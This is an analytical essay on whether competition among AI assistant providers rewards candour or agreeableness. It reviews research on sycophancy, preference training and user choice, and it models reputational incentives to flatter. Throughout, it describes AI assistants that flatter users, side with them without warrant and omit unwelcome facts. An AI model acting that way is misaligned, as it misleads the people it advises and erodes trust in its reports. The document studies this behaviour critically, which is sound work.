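# Whether competition among AI assistant providers rewards candour or agreeableness

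## What candour means in an AI assistant, and what a market could do with it

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, draft text and give advice in conversation. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI. Some developers publicly commit to making their assistants honest. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI asks for a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise" (quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, 2025). The same companies compete for users, who can leave an assistant whose answers annoy them. That competition could favour honest criticism, pleasant agreement, or a mix of products offering one or the other.

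### One request, three answers

Suppose a payroll clerk asks an assistant whether he should resign next month and start a business that posts hand-painted umbrellas to subscribers. He has eight months of savings and no orders. He also mentions that his supplier charges more per umbrella than he plans to charge his customers.

A warm and candid answer might acknowledge that he sounds worn out by his job and that the designs clearly took work. It would then point out that he loses money on every umbrella, and suggest that he keep the job until some customers have paid a price that covers his costs. A cold and candid answer gives the same arithmetic and advice in two sentences, without the sympathy. A warm and sycophantic answer praises his courage, calls the idea original and encourages him to quit, but doesn't mention the supplier's price.

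The two candid answers differ only in manner, but the two warm ones differ in content that bears on whether he should resign.

Candour is telling users what the evidence supports when they may not want to hear it, including that they are wrong. Warmth is a friendly manner, which can accompany candid or sycophantic content. Validation is telling users that their actions, feelings or views are right, which is sometimes true. The clerk, for example, may have good reason to be tired of payroll. Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that the facts do not warrant, given because it pleases the user. Agreeableness is the general tendency to side with, praise or soothe the user, whether or not this is warranted.

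The "because" in the definition of sycophancy may refer to a cause rather than a motive. A human flatterer wants something, but *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper without new data, attributes an assistant's flattery to its training data, training objectives and design, not to any intention.

Agreement alone is not evidence of sycophancy. If the clerk had two hundred paid orders and a healthy margin, a candid assistant would encourage him. Constant objection is not candour either. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one and, in two of its studies, with one that challenges the user. All three had identical instructions on tone, so the design separates content from manner. But the challenging assistant was told to question users' views and offer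 counterarguments whatever the merits of those views, so people's reactions to it are weak evidence of how they would react to candour.

An answer can also be sycophantic without being warm. It could list, in a flat tone, three figures on the growth of online retail and leave out the supplier's price. Researchers have paid less attention to this kind of omission. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with open capitulation on checkable facts, while five dealt with soothing users or sparing them uncomfortable feedback. They also asked 106 experts to rate behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, while deference through tone or the avoidance of critique scored 0.21, close to neutral. Leaving out the supplier's price to spare the clerk's feelings clearly fails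 the definition of candour above, whether or not experts would call it sycophancy.

A customer who wants candour could easily choose the wrong product by consulting only one sycophancy benchmark. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how far models go to protect a user's desired self-image, and Gemini ranks as the least sycophantic model on it. On SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic. Ye and colleagues attribute the reversal to the different behaviours the two benchmarks cover.

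### Why a friendly manner can cost candour

The manner of an assistant's answers is distinct from their content, but changing one can change the other. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. They took real conversations, rewrote the answers in a warmer style while trying to keep the content, and trained five models on the result. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user's message included a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals.

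The result is more convincing because the same researchers also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations, and those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. The warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one test, so a general loss of ability does not explain the errors. However, the warm rewrites included validating language, so the training may have taught some validation along with the tone. If so, part of the link between warmth and validation was built into the experiment.

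A provider can therefore offer warm candour, but it probably has to work on the candour separately. User ratings may not help much. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures how sycophantic an assistant seems to people, and not all of its components put people off. Excitement was associated with positive perceptions of the assistant, but obsequiousness was not. Perceived empathy also overlapped with perceived sycophancy, so a company that simply increases empathy may increase sycophancy as well.

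### How preference training can produce sycophancy

Preference training is adjusting a model so that it produces more of the responses that people, or a model imitating their judgments, rate highly. In the common version, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a score. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the ideal result of that adjustment with a standard formula:

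$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before the adjustment, $r(y)$ is its score, and $\beta$ is how hard the developer pushes toward high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time and corrects him half the time, and raters' modest preference for agreement gives agreeing answers a score one point higher. The share of agreeing answers then rises from 50% to about 73% with $\beta = 1$, and to about 88% with $\beta = 2$.

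To test whether agreement scores higher than correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they selected the highest-scoring response from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the questions where correction scored higher. Preference training therefore amplifies whichever kind of response scores higher, which in this test was correction on most of the questions.

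The test, though, used questions with checkable answers. A rater who judges advice about resigning has no known answer to check it against, and may lean more on whether the advice feels supportive. The researchers also suspect, but did not test, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the question rates the answer, because that person shares the misconception. Ordinary users who give a thumbs-up are rating answers to their own questions in this way. In a survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of experts agreed that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy.

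### How providers earn money

The market is very large. OpenAI told journalists in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying customers across consumer and business accounts, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). That is roughly one paying customer for every twelve weekly users. Google has reported a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta reported more than a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. The article cautions against comparing these figures with ChatGPT's, because a person who opens an app once a month counts in a monthly total but usually not in a weekly one.

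Most people pay nothing. The provider pays for the computing power they use, and recovers the money only if some of them later subscribe, if it sells advertising, or if investors value the size of the audience. Advertising income grows with visits and time spent, which gives a provider a reason to make conversations pleasant and long. Under a flat monthly subscription, long conversations cost the provider more and bring in nothing extra, so the provider benefits from renewals rather than time spent. A subscriber who gets a blunt answer in two minutes is therefore a valuable customer if they stay for years.

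Sales to businesses change the incentive again, because the buyer is often not the person who enjoys the flattery. An employer who buys an assistant to check contracts bears the loss if it misses an error. Business customers bring in a growing share of OpenAI's revenue, about 40%, and the company's finance chief expected 50% by the end of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). Software developers also pay for access to a model, by volume, and build their own products on it. The developer of a companionship app can instruct a model to be much more soothing than the model's maker would in its own app.

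Providers already offer different products at different prices. In August 2026 OpenAI gave free users unlimited text conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna and gave subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* describes the updated Sol as correcting users when simply agreeing would mislead them. But the reported fall in factual errors was similar for both models (68% for Sol and 62% for Luna, in internal tests), so this is weak evidence that OpenAI charges for candour.

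A casual user can easily switch by putting the same question to a rival's free assistant in another browser tab. Switching is harder for someone whose assistant has stored months of conversations and personal details, and harder still for an employee whose company has signed a contract. Google can also place Gemini inside a search engine that people already use. When switching is easy, the clerk can leave an assistant as soon as it criticises his plan. He can also leave one that flatters him, but only after he discovers the flattery, and he may have resigned by then.

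### Three outcomes and their signs

Competition could lead a provider to differentiate itself on candour, which means winning particular customers by offering candour that its rivals do not. This works only if enough customers want candour and can recognise it, and if rivals are slow to copy it. If every rival does copy it, no provider stands out, but users still get candid assistants, so similar products don't prove that candour lost out to agreeableness.

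Competition could also push providers toward agreeableness. A provider whose assistant tells the clerk that his plan loses money risks losing him to a rival whose assistant praises it. If enough users behave like that, even a provider that would prefer to be candid has to make its assistant more agreeable or lose users.

Or the market could split into segments, with different products or settings for groups of customers who want different things. OpenAI gave the commercial reason for such a split in 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that a single default "can't capture every preference" and describes a plan to let users choose among several default personalities. But these personalities may differ only in manner. If the friendly and blunt settings both tell the clerk that he would lose money on every umbrella, he has chosen only a tone, and there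 is no separate product for people who want validation.

| Outcome | Products | Prices | Movement of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiation on candour | One provider's assistants correct users more than rivals' do, release after release | Customers pay extra for the candid assistant, or accept fewer features at the same price | The candid provider gains users, especially those whom flattery has misled |
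| Race toward agreeableness | All providers' assistants side with users more over time, whatever the advertising promises | Candour earns no premium | Users leave when an assistant becomes more critical, and return when it softens |
| Separate segments | A lasting gap in content between products or settings | Prices differ by segment, for example higher for professional review | Users sort themselves by what they want, or use one product for work and another for comfort |

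*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) shows one way to track products. In its test, 54 models from eight companies answered the same 60 opening messages, and another model counted the considerations for and against the user's initial leaning. A rising share of supporting considerations across all eight companies would be consistent with a race towards agreeableness, but also with the companies using similar training methods with similar flaws. Evidence of a race has to include some reaction to rivals or users, such as a provider softening its assistant after losing customers.

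Changes in user numbers are just as easy to misread. ChatGPT's growth slowed in autumn 2025 after a backlash against a new model, GPT-5, but PYMNTS also cites stronger competition, and the total number of users does not separate their effects. People also switch assistants because of price, speed and how well the assistant programs.

### What "rewards" can refer to

Even if one assistant clearly won the market, it would still be unclear whether competition rewards what users choose now, what they would endorse later, or what serves them. These can differ. The clerk may prefer the flattering answer this evening but, a year later with his savings gone, wish he had read the candid one. Or he may never connect his losses with the advice, remember the assistant as the only one who believed in him, and sincerely recommend it to his friends, even though the advice had harmed him.

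OpenAI drew part of this distinction when it withdrew an overly flattering update in April 2025, saying that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, but it still measures how users feel. Retention, the share of users who come back over a given period, reflects the clerk's interests even less well, since people return to products out of habit, because they have no better option, or because an employer pays.

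What serves users is the hardest of these to measure, and sycophancy is an imperfect guide to it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant made people less willing to take responsibility. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, however, a chatbot that was sycophantic by the study's own measure still made the average participant's behaviour less polarised, perhaps because even an answer that leans the user's way can bring up something he had not considered. A flattering assistant may leave some users better off than no assistant. But in a market where the clerk can choose among several assistants, the flattering answer should be compared with the candid one he could have had for the same price.

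## What users prefer when assistants differ in how much they agree

Users reward agreement in some conversations but not in others. People who discuss a quarrel with an assistant rate the assistant more highly when it takes their side, and say they are more likely to use it again. People who want help with a tax estimate or an investment like an assistant slightly less when its instructions make it extra supportive. Both findings come from experiments with well over a thousand participants. The experiments tested different amounts of agreement, so the findings conflict less than they seem to.

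### When the user is in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict with another person and discuss it with an assistant over eight turns. One version of the assistant endorsed the user's actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do, while the other disapproved of them. To help people remember a conflict, the researchers showed them four examples and asked for a similar one from their own lives. In an earlier version of the paper, they explain that they chose ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts to leave room for opinions to change and to avoid distressing anyone.

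Participants who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, or about 9%. They said they were more likely to return with similar questions, by 0.61 points, or 13%. They also trusted its ability and integrity more. But they were about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or do something else to repair the relationship.

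The other two experiments, with 1,605 participants, used written scenarios. Participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, while the response from OpenAI's GPT-4o had supported that person. Participants read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the forum. They again rated the sycophantic reply higher for quality, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other, and it changed their judgments more than the live chat had changed those of its participants. Willingness to repair the relationship fell by 28% and 21%.

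Cheng and colleagues examined letters that participants wrote to the other person. They found an apology or an admission of fault in 75% of letters from the non-sycophantic group and 50% of those from the sycophantic group. Users therefore preferred the assistant that made them less likely to apologise. However, the experiment covered only letters and intentions, and nobody checked whether any real friendship suffered.

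The study also compared approval with disapproval, not sycophancy with candour. In the written scenarios, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think disapproval was warranted. The live conflicts had no such verdict, so some of the "sycophantic" answers there may have been fair. The researchers didn't include a neutral assistant because participants often read neutral replies as quiet approval.

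*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a choice experiment in which 500 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then had a three-turn conversation with each of three unlabelled assistants: one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order in which they met the assistants made a difference.

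This result shows that people prefer agreement even when the alternatives include an assistant that doesn't criticise them. It is less clear how much they would prefer an agreeable assistant to a well-made candid one. The researchers produced the neutral answers by having a model write a reply and then strip out any validating language, which may also have removed some ordinary kindness. Three turns may be too few for a user to benefit from being challenged. 45.4% of participants chose one of the two less agreeable assistants, which is a large minority for a provider to ignore.

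People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely to say it understood them best, but not more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said its advice was the most objective.

Those reasons differ from what people say they want before talking to an assistant. When the same researchers asked 228 people what support they would want in a personal situation, they valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but had no clear preference for practical advice and new perspectives. In another experiment, 391 people discussed a situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. The sycophantic one scored higher on emotional support and recognition, but not on information. A provider that relied on surveys might conclude that users come for information and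 build a more candid assistant than they would choose.

### Agreement without the compliments

Readers preferred to be told that they were right even when the reply was neutral in tone. In one scenario experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested whether friendliness explained the preference. They wrote the sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies in two styles, one warm, informal and human-like and the other neutral and machine-like. The style had no significant effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, how they rated quality or how likely they were to return.

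The one exception was trust in the assistant's integrity. Sycophancy raised it, but by less when the reply was warm. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval that extends almost to zero, and it deserves attention mainly because another experiment found something similar.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) reports an experiment in which 224 people discussed self-driving cars with an assistant. The assistant either adapted its position to the user's opinion or kept to a balanced view, and its manner was either complimentary or neutral. Adapting to the user's opinion made the complimentary assistant seem less authentic and lowered trust in it, but made the neutral assistant seem more authentic and raised trust. Drawing on earlier work on persuasion, the researchers suggest that people may accept one pleasant signal at face value but suspect a motive when several arrive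 together. Most people have little personally at stake in self-driving cars, so the effect might be different in a conversation about a family quarrel.

Onlookers also respond differently to agreement and flattery. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, two groups of nearly 300 people read conversations between a chatbot and someone else, and said whether they would use that chatbot. The more they thought it flattered or tried to please, the less interested they were in using it (correlations of −0.18 and −0.23), but their interest was unrelated to uncritical agreement (0.01 and 0.07). The lack of a relationship with agreement doesn't contradict the choice experiment, because reading a chatbot agree with a stranger is a poor substitute for having it agree with you. The dislike of flattery is more informative, since it appears in both groups and fits Sun and Wang's findings.

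If users object to anything, it is probably the compliments. Their complaints may therefore not push providers towards candour, because a provider could respond by removing the praise and keeping the agreement.

### More sycophancy than usual

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested whether users want more sycophancy than they already get. Its 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments, forecasting a company's earnings or estimating a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning, then were randomly assigned either to decide alone or to talk for a few minutes with one of two chatbots.

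The baseline chatbot had instructions meant to reproduce the style of products like ChatGPT, and its level of sycophancy was typical of the commercial models the researchers checked. The second chatbot had the same instructions plus a request to help the participant feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The participant's leaning was supported by 62% of the considerations the baseline chatbot raised and 77% of those the more sycophantic chatbot raised. The 77% share was higher than that of any of the 54 commercial models in the comparison.

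Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot, which gave them extra support, 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, on five-point scales where the average was about 3.5. They also chose to keep it 1.5 percentage points less often.

Unlike the ratings, the choice to keep a chatbot had a real consequence. After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted one of their future conversations to be with the same chatbot or a different one. They knew that one of these choices would be carried out for a randomly selected 1% of them. For those selected, the final conversation used the same model and instructions if they had answered "same", and changed both if they had answered "different". Nobody could gain by answering insincerely, which makes the choice better evidence than a hypothetical rating.

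The incentive was still weak, since each participant had a one in a hundred chance of affecting a single conversation of about three minutes. Participants also did not know which version of the chatbot they had, so choosing "different" meant risking an unknown alternative, and about 65% stayed with what they had. The choice therefore measures satisfaction with the last conversation more than a preference for less sycophancy.

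The 1.5-point difference could also be due to chance, because it is significant only at the 10% level. With a standard error of 0.8 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 0.1, which makes a large unmet demand for sycophancy unlikely.

The choice of model mattered more than the extra sycophancy. The researchers ran each set of instructions on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2. Participants chose to keep the newer model 5.6 points more often, nearly four times the effect of the extra sycophancy. They also found it 0.18 points more useful and 0.12 points more enjoyable. A provider that wants to keep users would therefore probably do better to improve its model than to adjust how much it agrees. The advantage of a better model lasts only until rivals catch up. Once several assistants are about equally capable, small differences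 in how much they agree could decide more choices.

In these tasks the baseline chatbot, which was less sycophantic, was also more helpful. It brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, while the more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect. On tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic one reduced them by less, though the difference was not always significant. The more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their decisions, though those decisions were probably less accurate than with the baseline, and people liked it slightly less.

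Participants also showed some judgment about when to ask for help. Before each decision, the researchers asked participants whether they would rather talk to an AI about this task or save the conversation for a later one, and again made some of the choices count. Participants wanted the conversation more for complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less for moral ones. They tended to ask for it on the tasks where they later found it more useful.

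### What happens over weeks

A single conversation may be poor evidence of whether people will keep using an assistant, because they might tire of an agreeable one or come to value a challenging one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a three-week experiment with 1,364 participants who were representative of the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations about topics such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, because uncritical support could be harmful in them.

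The preference for sycophancy persisted over the three weeks. Compared with the other two groups, people with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and had stronger intentions to follow the advice. Their feeling of being understood also grew faster than it did with the neutral assistant, even though neither assistant remembered earlier conversations.

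Agreeing with users seems to help an assistant compete with their friends and family, as well as with other assistants. Participants normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. The sycophantic group was also a little less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic assistant felt less need to discuss the matter further and expected it to take more effort to make someone close to them understand.

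None of this measures retention directly. Participants dropped out at similar rates whichever assistant they had, and 84.3% of those with an assistant completed all twelve sessions. But participants received payment and a $10 bonus for finishing, so these figures don't show whether unpaid users would keep returning to an assistant that criticises their ideas.

The appeal of friendliness seems to fade with time, whereas the appeal of agreement did not. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of one model, from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity at different strengths. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have feelings and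 experiences, and expressed personal interest in the user.

People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth, partly because they grew to like the cold versions. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Yet those versions made people sadder to end their conversations and more interested in having an AI companion. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the assistant more over the month while liking it less.

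This is a problem for any provider that treats return visits as a sign of satisfaction. It also weakens the hope that users who tire of sycophancy will leave, since they may stay anyway. But the trial is only indirect evidence about sycophancy, because it varied how warm the assistant was and how much it sought a relationship with the user, not how much it agreed with the user's views.

### Why the results differ

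The table sets out the main differences between the experiments.

| Experiment | Comparison | Topic | Measure of preference | Duration | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Disapproval against a typical level of sycophancy | A real quarrel | Stated intention to return | One session | Sycophantic |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, choice experiment | Challenging, neutral and sycophantic | A personal situation | Stated choice among three | One session | Sycophantic, by 54.6% |
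| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, repeated use | Challenging, neutral and sycophantic | Personal decisions of doubtful wisdom | Ratings after each session | Three weeks | Sycophantic |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Typical against more than typical | Decision tasks, many with money at stake | Ratings and a choice that could count | One session of about an hour | Typical, by a little |
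| Kirk and colleagues | Five strengths of relationship-seeking | Emotional topics or politics | Ratings after each session | Four weeks | Moderate strength |

The three-week experiment found a clear preference for sycophancy, while the one-hour experiment found a slight preference against more of it. The difference in duration does not explain this disagreement. If sycophancy pleased people less over time, the longer experiment should have found a weaker preference for it.

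The incentives don't explain much either. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people's ratings, which had no consequences, showed the same preference as their choice, which did. There was no sign that they claimed to like agreement and then chose differently when the choice counted. The incentive was also so weak that it could hardly have reversed a strong preference.

The amount of agreement is a better explanation. Cheng and colleagues compared an assistant that disapproved with one that was about as sycophantic as commercial products. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested sycophancy from about that commercial level upward. The two results are compatible because people can easily prefer the commercial level both to disapproval and to greater sycophancy.

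The topic probably matters too. In a quarrel, the user's view of himself as a decent person is at stake, and there is no correct answer to check against. He has less pride at stake in a tax estimate, and he loses a bonus if the assistant lets him get it wrong. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) reports a task-based experiment with 100 participants. People whose model agreed with false beliefs relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less by the end, while trust rose in the other group. The models of 2024 are long out of date, but people are probably still irritated when they are misled about something they can check.

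Some of the 30 decision tasks were moral, and the baseline chatbot shifted choices in those about as much as in the others. This is weak evidence about quarrels, because deciding how much of three dollars to send to a stranger doesn't threaten anyone's self-image. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* acknowledges that sycophancy may have stronger effects in matters closer to a person's identity.

How much the personal conversations matter commercially depends on how common they are. In a survey Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The decision tasks may therefore be closer to what most users do most of the time. But a provider usually sells one assistant for everything, and a user may judge it by a single personal conversation, such as one in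 which it told him he had treated his brother badly.

The experiments don't separate the amount of agreement from the topic. None of them offered people with a personal quarrel both a commercial level of sycophancy and a known higher one, so it remains possible that people with personal problems would welcome more sycophancy than commercial assistants now supply.

### Whether users have a preferred level of agreement

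*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that existing assistants may already be near the user's "bliss point", meaning the level of validation that users like best. On this hypothesis, liking rises as an assistant moves from opposing the user to agreeing, reaches a peak, and falls once the agreement becomes excessive. The simplest curve with that shape is

$$L(a) = L_{\max} - k\,(a - a^*)^2$$

where $a$ is the amount of agreement, $L(a)$ is how much users like the assistant, $a^*$ is the level they like best, and $k$ is how quickly their liking falls as the assistant moves away from that level.

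The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so a provider near the peak could noticeably change how much its assistant agrees with users and see little change in ratings. This could explain the small differences of 0.07 and 0.03 points. Another possible explanation is that users care little about sycophancy in decision tasks, which would make $k$ small everywhere.

Comparing two chatbots reveals little about where the peak of the curve lies. If the curve is symmetrical, users prefer the less agreeable of two assistants whenever the peak is below the midpoint between them. The two chatbots supported the user's leaning with 62% and 77% of their considerations, so the midpoint is about 70%. The preferred level could be 65%, close to what providers offer now. It could also be 45%, in which case a provider could win users by being less sycophantic than its rivals. The experiment couldn't distinguish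 these cases because it had no chatbot below the current commercial level. It provides evidence that the peak for such tasks is not far above that level, but no evidence against a peak well below it.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues compared five levels instead of two, on a scale of relationship-seeking from −1 to +1. People liked the version at +0.5 best and the version at +1 less. The median model released in 2025 sat at about +0.28, so making it more relationship-seeking could still have made it more appealing. Agreement may not have the same peak, because someone who dislikes an assistant that claims to have feelings may still like it to agree with his view of his brother.

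Another account fits the evidence about equally well: users may like agreement without limit and dislike only obvious flattery. The added instruction in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* made the chatbot both more agreeable and more flattering in all 30 tasks, so the flattery alone could have put participants off. Sun and Wang's results point in this direction, since agreement raised trust as long as it came without compliments. If this account is right, a provider can keep making its assistant more agreeable without putting users off, as long as it avoids obvious flattery.

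The level of support that users prefer on average could also differ from what individual users prefer. If half of users liked 50% support best and half liked 80%, with equally steep preference curves, the average would peak at 65%, a level that neither half particularly wants. This is a real concern because users split in the choice experiment, with 54.6% wanting the sycophantic assistant and the rest wanting something less agreeable.

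Even a confirmed peak would show only that competition stops making assistants more agreeable at some point, which depends on what users enjoy. Assistants at that point might still lack candour. The clerk's preferred assistant, for example, might not mention the supplier's price until its fourth paragraph, after three paragraphs on the promise of the umbrella market.

An experiment to settle the matter would need at least five levels of agreement, with two below the level of commercial assistants and two above. Researchers could measure agreement by the share of supporting considerations, as in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, and adjust it in small steps using Kirk and colleagues' method. They would use cases in which the user is known to be mistaken, like the clerk's plan, so that more agreement means more sycophancy. They would test each level with and without compliments. The same people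 would bring both personal quarrels and practical decisions, which would separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the amount of agreement.

The choice of assistant would have to have real consequences for participants. They could use any of the assistants for several weeks, switch whenever they liked, and receive the same payment whether they used one or not. The hypothesis would be confirmed only if use and liking rose with agreement up to some level and fell significantly beyond it. A curve that merely flattened would not be enough, because a provider would lose nothing by making its assistant agree more than that. If the fall appeared only in the versions with compliments, the hypothesis would hold for flattery but not for agreement.

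Such an experiment would be expensive for a university. Researchers would need about 16,000 people per group, if each made a single choice, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 percentage points from a base of 65%. The providers, with hundreds of millions of users each, could recruit that many in an afternoon.

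## Whether users can tell flattery from good advice

Users who want candour can reward a provider for it only if they recognise it. Participants in the choice experiment, 45% of whom picked a less agreeable assistant, had just tried all three side by side. A customer normally has to judge whether an assistant is candid from a single answer, with no other assistant's answer to compare.

Users can easily judge some answers. A programmer who asks for a function that sorts invoices by date can run it and see within seconds if it puts March before February. If it does, she will know the code is wrong even if the assistant complimented her, and she will have a good reason to switch to a rival whose code passes the same test.

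Personal advice is closer to a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after using it. After a car repair, for example, the driver knows that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether he was wrong to skip his brother's wedding, and it tells him that he had good reasons and owes no apology. Two years later the brothers barely speak. The man can't find out whether an apology would have helped. The advice also affects how he interprets the result, because if it convinced him that his brother is unreasonable, the silence looks to him like further proof.

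The payroll clerk's umbrella business falls somewhere between the two. He will learn whether it makes money, but perhaps not until a year after he resigned. Even then, one result is weak evidence about the advice, because bad plans sometimes succeed and good ones sometimes fail. Programming also has a credence part, because a test shows whether a function works but not whether the assistant's praise for the design of the whole program was deserved. How well customers can tell flattery from good advice depends on how soon and how easily they can check it. A company that tries an assistant on contracts with known errors can check much more than the clerk can.

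### How a reputation for accuracy can reward flattery

Concern for its reputation may not lead a provider to be accurate. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models newspapers whose readers want only the truth but cannot directly observe how accurate a newspaper is. Because the newspapers want readers to think them accurate, they slant their reports toward what readers already believe.

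The same reasoning applies to an adviser. Suppose a user is 70% sure that his plan is good. He gives even odds that his adviser is an expert, who is always right, or a guesser, who flips a coin. An expert would say "good" with a probability of 70%, since that is how likely the user thinks the plan is to be good, while a guesser would say it with a probability of 50%. If the adviser says "good", the probability that he is an expert becomes

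$$P(\text{expert} \mid \text{"good"}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.58$$

If the adviser says "bad", the same calculation gives 0.375. The user may later see how the plan turns out, which changes the adviser's reputation again.

| Adviser's verdict | User never learns the outcome | Plan fails | Plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.58 | 0 | 0.67 |
| "Bad" | 0.375 | 0.67 | 0 |

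An adviser can have reason to flatter even a user who reasons correctly and isn't vain. If the user thinks his plan is probably good, he will conclude that an adviser who calls it bad is probably wrong. An adviser who wants to seem expert therefore gains by calling it good, unless the user is likely to find out how the plan turned out.

How likely that has to be depends on what the adviser knows. Suppose he is not an expert, but has noticed the supplier's price and puts the chance of failure at 80%. If the user is certain to learn the outcome, saying "bad" gives the adviser an expected reputation of 0.53, and saying "good" gives him 0.13. If the user never learns it, the figures are 0.375 and 0.58. Let $\mu$ be the probability that the user learns the outcome. Honesty is then better for the adviser's reputation when

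$$0.53\mu + 0.375(1-\mu) > 0.13\mu + 0.58(1-\mu)$$

which holds when $\mu$ is above about 0.34. The programmer who runs her tests is far above that level, and the man who skipped the wedding is far below it.

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's full model, readers know that a paper has this incentive and allow for it. The less expert papers receive a signal that is right with probability $\pi$, and readers believe with probability $\theta$ that one particular answer is true. If readers never learn the truth, these papers misreport the following share of the signals that contradict readers' belief:

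$$\sigma = \frac{(2\theta - 1)(1-\pi)}{\theta(1-\pi) + (1-\theta)\pi}$$

When users are 70% sure that their plans are good ($\theta = 0.7$) and $\pi = 0.8$, an adviser of this kind reports about 21% of his unfavourable findings as favourable. He warns 63% of the people whose plans are bad, while an honest adviser with the same knowledge would warn 80%. If users are 75% sure of their plans, he misreports 29% of his unfavourable findings, so more confident users get more flattery. He doesn't misreport more often because users would then start to treat "good" as a sign that an adviser is not an expert.

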